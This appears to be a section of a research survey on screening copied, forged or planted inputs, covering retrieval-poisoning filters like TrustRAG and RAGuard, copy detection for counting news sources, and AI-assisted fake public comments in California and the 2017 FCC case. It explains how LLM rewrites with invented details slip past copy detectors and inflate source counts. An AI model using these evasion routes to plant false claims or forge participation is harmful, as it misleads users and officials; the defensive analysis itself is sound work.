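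Metales and colleagues look at the text of the reports instead. Their system groups reports that seem to be copies and shows the language model only the earliest from each group. Comparing strings of words linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. They therefore added a test based on the idea that a journalist who covers an event independently will usually find another witness or number. The test lists the names, numbers and quotations in the later report and treats it as a copy if fewer than 40% are new.

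They tried this on real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. The table shows how often phi4 accepted the false ones.

| How the false claim spread | phi4 sees every report | phi4 sees one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that collude without copying | 62% | 61% |

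Acceptance of true claims fell only from 51% to 49%. With Llama 3.2 it fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had also made that model more likely to accept true claims. The researchers point out that the result for reprints is partly circular, because they had used the same text comparison to find the reprints.

Copy detection cannot detect colluding outlets when each writes its own article. Identifying them would take evidence from outside the text, such as who owns the outlets.

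### Testing a count of sources

A count of independent reports should rise when an independent report is added but not when a copy is. Testing this requires reports whose origins are known. Researchers can generate such reports with a language model, but these may not be representative of real ones. The test for new names and figures caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles that relied on the same source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add details of their own. A better test set would use newsroom records of where each story came from.

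The test should also include an attacker who knows how the count works and can add more copies. If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten. A rule that accepts any claim with two independent sources would then accept most false claims that had been copied ten times. In tests with networks of ten rewrites, the misses tended to occur in the same few networks, so copies got through in fewer networks than independence would predict. An evaluation could report how much effort an attacker needs to add one more source to the count. At present, a rewrite with a few invented details is often enough, and it takes almost no effort.

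Even a perfect count of origins wouldn't establish the truth, because ten reporters can interview ten different people who have all heard the same rumour. The most direct test would use claims whose truth later became known. If counting origins helps, then among claims that appeared in ten documents, those with five independent origins should turn out to be true more often than those with one. The bookshop study comes closest, because it checked its answers against the covers of the books. Metales and colleagues say that no one has yet run such a test on claims that occur naturally in the news.

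## What screening costs honest contributors

Suppose a screen catches 90% of planted inputs and removes 5% of honest ones. The share of removed inputs that are planted depends on how many planted inputs there were. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

| | 1% planted | 20% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted inputs removed | 90 of 100 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Honest inputs removed | 495 of 9,900 | 400 of 8,000 |
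| Honest share of the removed inputs | 85% | 18% |
| Planted share of the inputs kept | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Most of the inputs this screen removes are honest unless more than about 5.3% of all inputs are planted. An operator can't easily tell from the number of removals whether planted inputs exceed that share, because the screen would remove 5% of inputs if none were planted and 5.85% if 1% were.

An average rate can also hide a large difference between groups. A screen that removes 5% of inputs overall might remove 2% from nine-tenths of contributors and 32% from the remaining tenth, perhaps those writing in a second language.

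How much these losses matter depends on what the system does with the inputs. Losing 5% of a million honest star ratings at random would hardly change their mean. But a question-answering system may have only one passage that contains the answer.

### How much evidence a text filter discards

Jung and colleagues measured how TrustRAG, which screens out tight groups of passages, affects accuracy when there is no attack. They used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The model scored 3.28% with no documents, so the filter eliminated about nine tenths of the benefit of retrieval. Accuracy stayed between 4.32% and 12.62% across the whole range of settings for how tight a group had to be before TrustRAG removed it.

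NeoQA is probably close to a worst case for this filter, because articles about one invented event are likely to resemble each other and the model has no stored knowledge that could confirm them. But articles about breaking news also have both properties.

On HotpotQA, an older collection, TrustRAG removed only 12.78% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.10% to 43.70%. The model scored 37.20% with no documents, so the filter removed 5.4 of the 11.9 points that retrieval had added, or nearly half.

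Jung and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses in TrustRAG, because it resisted their attack better than most other defences did. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) also had a reason, because *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* proposed a rival filter, RAGuard. Both groups found that TrustRAG discarded a lot of honest text. The table shows the share of clean passages that each filter flagged, with a range across four attacks in the middle column.

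| Questions | TrustRAG, no attack | TrustRAG, under attack | RAGuard, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.5% | 52–56% | 4.3% |
| MS MARCO | 47.2% | 64–67% | 2.5% |
| HotpotQA | 33.1% | 67–74% | 6.3% |

TrustRAG discarded more honest passages when planted ones were mixed in, so an attacker can deprive the model of evidence even if the filter catches every planted passage. An ordinary perplexity filter flagged 14% to 22% of clean passages when there was no attack.

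The two teams' figures for TrustRAG on HotpotQA, 12.78% and 33.1%, differ widely, perhaps because the teams used different questions and language models. The gap suggests that a single false positive rate for a filter doesn't mean much without the test conditions.

RAGuard's own low rates call for some caution. It fetches 15 passages instead of five and splits each in two. It flags a passage if the two halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half's perplexity is unusually high, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. The cut-offs come from 1,000 random texts in the same collection. As described, the similarity rule would flag nearly everything, because a search system fetches the passages most similar to the question out of millions. The program that Cheng and colleagues tested presumably differs slightly from this description.

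When a filter wrongly drops a web page, the quality of the answer falls. Blocking forum pages, for example, made deep-research agents' answers slightly worse. When a filter wrongly drops a submission to a public consultation, it also silences someone who had a right to be heard.

### 20,000 emails to an air district

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted on rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The board typically receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

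The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company and took credit for the campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

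Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes how the district's staff became suspicious and examined the emails' language and metadata. They then contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

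Three forgeries among five replies is alarming, but five replies are too few to show how common forgery was among the other emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of forgeries could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because people who find a forged letter in their name may be more likely to reply than people who sent a real one and forgot about it. Of the 172 emails, as few as 3 or as many as 170 could be forgeries. The district said it couldn't draw a definite conclusion.

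A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't have corrected for differences between people who reply and people who don't. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 replies, so at the same response rate the staff would have had to contact about 3,300 people.

Another odd sign was an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages that appeared to be from different people also came from a single CiviClick address, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because advocacy software often sends messages on its users' behalf.

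CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign, although the company offers that service to other clients. He suggested that the people who disowned their messages might have forgotten them. Citing confidentiality agreements, he declined to explain how CiviClick had generated the comments or found the senders. The company has said it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine letters would mean a response rate under 4%, which isn't absurd.

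Nobody outside the campaign can say how much of it was real. A detector of AI-written text can't show whether the named people agreed to the messages, which is the most important question. If Clevinger is right about how the letters were written, the detector would have passed the forged ones along with the rest. It would also have flagged a letter that a resident wrote and then asked a chatbot to tidy up.

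The emails' effect on the vote is uncertain too. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and that about 250 people joined the board's meeting. Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The emails were also far more one-sided than the hearing. An observer who watched it for Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* thought the speakers were all real people, with many on each side.

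Hearings aren't a reliable measure of public opinion either. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* (2026) cites a study of 115 California cities in which people who spoke at hearings were older than other residents and more likely to be white, male and homeowners.

### What copied text gave away in 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced millions of comments in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them. One college student, using invented names, had submitted more than 7 million comments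 against repeal.

Many of these comments could be detected because their text was nearly identical. Some campaigns tried to hide this by swapping phrases within a template. A template with ten slots and three phrases for each can produce 59,049 different letters, so a search for exact copies would miss most of the connections. But the ideas stay in the same order, and the phrases come from the same set. The data scientist Jeff Kao used embeddings and clustering to find 1.3 million comments built from one such template.

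A language model can write every letter from scratch, with a different opening, a different argument and an invented family. The letters then share no template, but they may still arrive in bursts or from the same servers. However, these patterns point to an organised campaign, which is usually legal.

### Counting people, texts or arguments

Unions, churches and environmental groups have long given their members letters to sign. Someone who agrees with every word has no reason to write their own, and someone with two jobs may not have the time. Near-identical wording is therefore poor evidence of fraud, even though it is good evidence of coordination.

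Suppose a council receives 10,000 responses about a new road. Of these, 9,000 are copies of one letter against it. Another 400 people wrote their own letters against it, and 600 wrote their own in favour.

| Method | Against the road | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Count every response | 94% | 6% |
| Count each different text once | 40% | 60% |
| Count every response, but two thirds of the copies are forged and removed | 85% | 15% |
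| Count every response, but 95% of the copies are forged and removed | 59% | 41% |

Removing duplicates reverses the result, but removing only the forgeries would not, even if just one copy in twenty were genuine. A written summary might give one sentence to the copied letter's argument and several paragraphs to the arguments in the other thousand letters, without showing how many people made each argument.

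Each method suits a different purpose. Officials who want to know whether they have overlooked a problem with the road need the arguments, and a thousand copies of a letter add nothing to the first. If they want to know how many residents care about the road, they need to count people, though a survey would be better because respondents aren't a random sample. Most consultations are in principle about reasons rather than totals, but totals still impress people, and several members of the air district's board referred to concerned citizens when they explained their votes.

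### A law about who counts as a person

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law responding to these campaigns. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rule-making. Agencies therefore don't have to treat an automated comment as if a member of the public had sent it. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has taken part.

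The ban covers forgery only when the forger uses AI. If CiviClick's account is correct, the ban wouldn't have applied to the emails in Southern California, though other laws against fraud or impersonation might. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) describes a similar dispute in the Bay Area, where ten people disowned letters sent in their names and the group behind the campaign also denied using AI.

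Opponents of California's SB 1159 worried about its effect on honest contributors. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), the campaign group Oakland Privacy points out that advocates lawfully send thousands or even millions of comments, and that officials would have no clear criteria for telling these from fraudulent ones. Checking properly could mean asking people who they are, although California lets them comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could simply declare someone to be an AI and ignore them.

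Legislators amended the bill to protect people who use AI to help them take part, including people with disabilities who rely on assistive technology. The protection applies only if they contribute at a volume and frequency "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This condition is a kind of outlier screen. A journalist who uses AI to send the same records request to every agency in the state might fail it, and so might a retired engineer who comments on every planning application.

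The law also lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier act. As the committee describes them, these tools check images, audio and video. They might expose a fake speaker on a video call, but they wouldn't help with an emailed letter.

### Letting a model read the responses

Agencies are also starting to use AI to read what people send them. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), by MHCLG Digital at the UK housing ministry, reports on a trial of PlanAI. The University of Liverpool built the tool with the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, using 15 years of local consultation data. It sorts each response, or part of one, by subject, then summarises everything said about a given policy or site. It summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that had taken 18.5 hours by hand.

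Five more authorities began testing it in early 2026. Their planning officers check whether the summaries properly capture the responses. In Greater Cambridge, a related tool summarises each comment as the respondent submits it, and the respondent can amend the summary before it goes to the councils.

That second check is useful because the person best able to spot a distorted summary sees it in time to correct it. It doesn't cover the next step, in which the system combines thousands of comments and a respondent can't easily tell whether their point was included. Neither check shows whether the responses are genuine, since an accurate summary of 20,000 forged letters would still pass an officer's comparison.

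### Minority opinions in summaries

A model can leave some views out of a summary even when every response is genuine and none has been screened out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on opinions collected from Americans. For each of two questions, on tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most people's. A separate model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

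People who considered themselves in the minority got lower scores from all the models. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For scale, the best and worst models in the study's main comparison differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores. The scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, though this was much higher than any general-purpose model achieved.

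The researchers also identified minority opinions in a second way that bears directly on screening. They turned the responses into embeddings, grouped them by stance or topic, and used the local outlier factor to find the most unusual tenth of each group on tariffs. One of these responses argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another, on the AI question, came from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha. The unusual responses scored an average of 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the difference.

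An agency that used the same detector and settings to screen responses before summarising them would delete the responses that the summary already tends to underrepresent.

The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in the minority had written fairly typical text, often in hesitant language. A screen for unusual text would keep most of what they wrote, but their views could still get lost in the summary. Checking that a screen is fair to one kind of minority therefore doesn't show that it is fair to another.

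Combining screens can exclude more honest contributors. A filter for dense groups removes people who signed a shared letter, and a filter for outliers removes people with unusual views. An agency that used both would keep mostly people who had written their own version of a common opinion.

### Alternatives to deletion

Opponents can also exploit deletion. If an agency throws out every copy of a letter once it finds some forgeries among them, anyone who wants to silence a genuine campaign has a motive to forge a few copies. Methods that keep suspect inputs in view are less vulnerable to this.

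The simplest approach is to label suspect messages. An agency can keep every message on the record and note that 9,000 have the same wording, that they came through one company, and how many of the senders it has reached. The label should describe the evidence without judging whether the messages are genuine, since "unverified" is true of most honest comments too. Labels can also influence a language model too strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, treated three labelled reprints as less reliable than a single report.

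Down-weighting goes further. In the example at the start of this section, a flagged input could get a weight equal to its chance of being honest, which is 0.85 at 1% contamination and 0.18 at 20%. Deletion gives it a weight of zero in both cases. However, the accuracy of the weights depends on the estimated contamination fraction, which is usually a guess. Weights are also easier to defend for star ratings than for citizens' letters to a council, because few people would be happy to learn that their letter had counted for less than others.

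Human review works well when a person can see something the screen missed, such as sarcasm, a translation or an honest explanation for an odd number, but it is slow. If 1% of 20,000 comments are planted, the screen in the example would flag 1,170 comments, of which about 990 would be honest. Reading all 1,170 at five minutes each would take nearly 100 hours. For forged letters, the reviewer also has to contact the sender, and the air district's experience suggests that few will answer months later.

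It is probably better to ask people when they comment. The district is considering a secure website for comments and some form of human verification for every submission. But Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who supported the defeated rules, worries that extra safeguards will discourage people from taking part. A lighter option, which one planner suggested to Planning Magazine, is to ask only for a postcode, though anyone with a list of addresses could supply one as easily as a resident.

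An appeal lets honest contributors who were wrongly excluded be reinstated. For this to work, the agency must tell people that it has excluded them and why, and leave them enough time to appeal before the decision. Even then, many won't appeal. If a third of the 495 honest contributors in the first example appealed successfully, 330 would still be missing. The agency may be unable to notify anonymous commenters, and the owner of a web page that a chatbot's filter has dropped will normally never find out.

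The last option is to report the result with and without the suspect inputs. If both versions support the same decision, nobody needs to settle which inputs were genuine. If they don't, decision-makers at least know how much depends on the screening. A question-answering system could answer once from all the passages and once from only those that passed the screening, then tell the user when the answers differ. This roughly doubles the computation for each answer, and it can expose users to a planted claim that deletion would have removed.

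For the air district, such a report could have shown that opinion was divided at the hearing but one-sided in the inbox, and how few senders had confirmed their messages.
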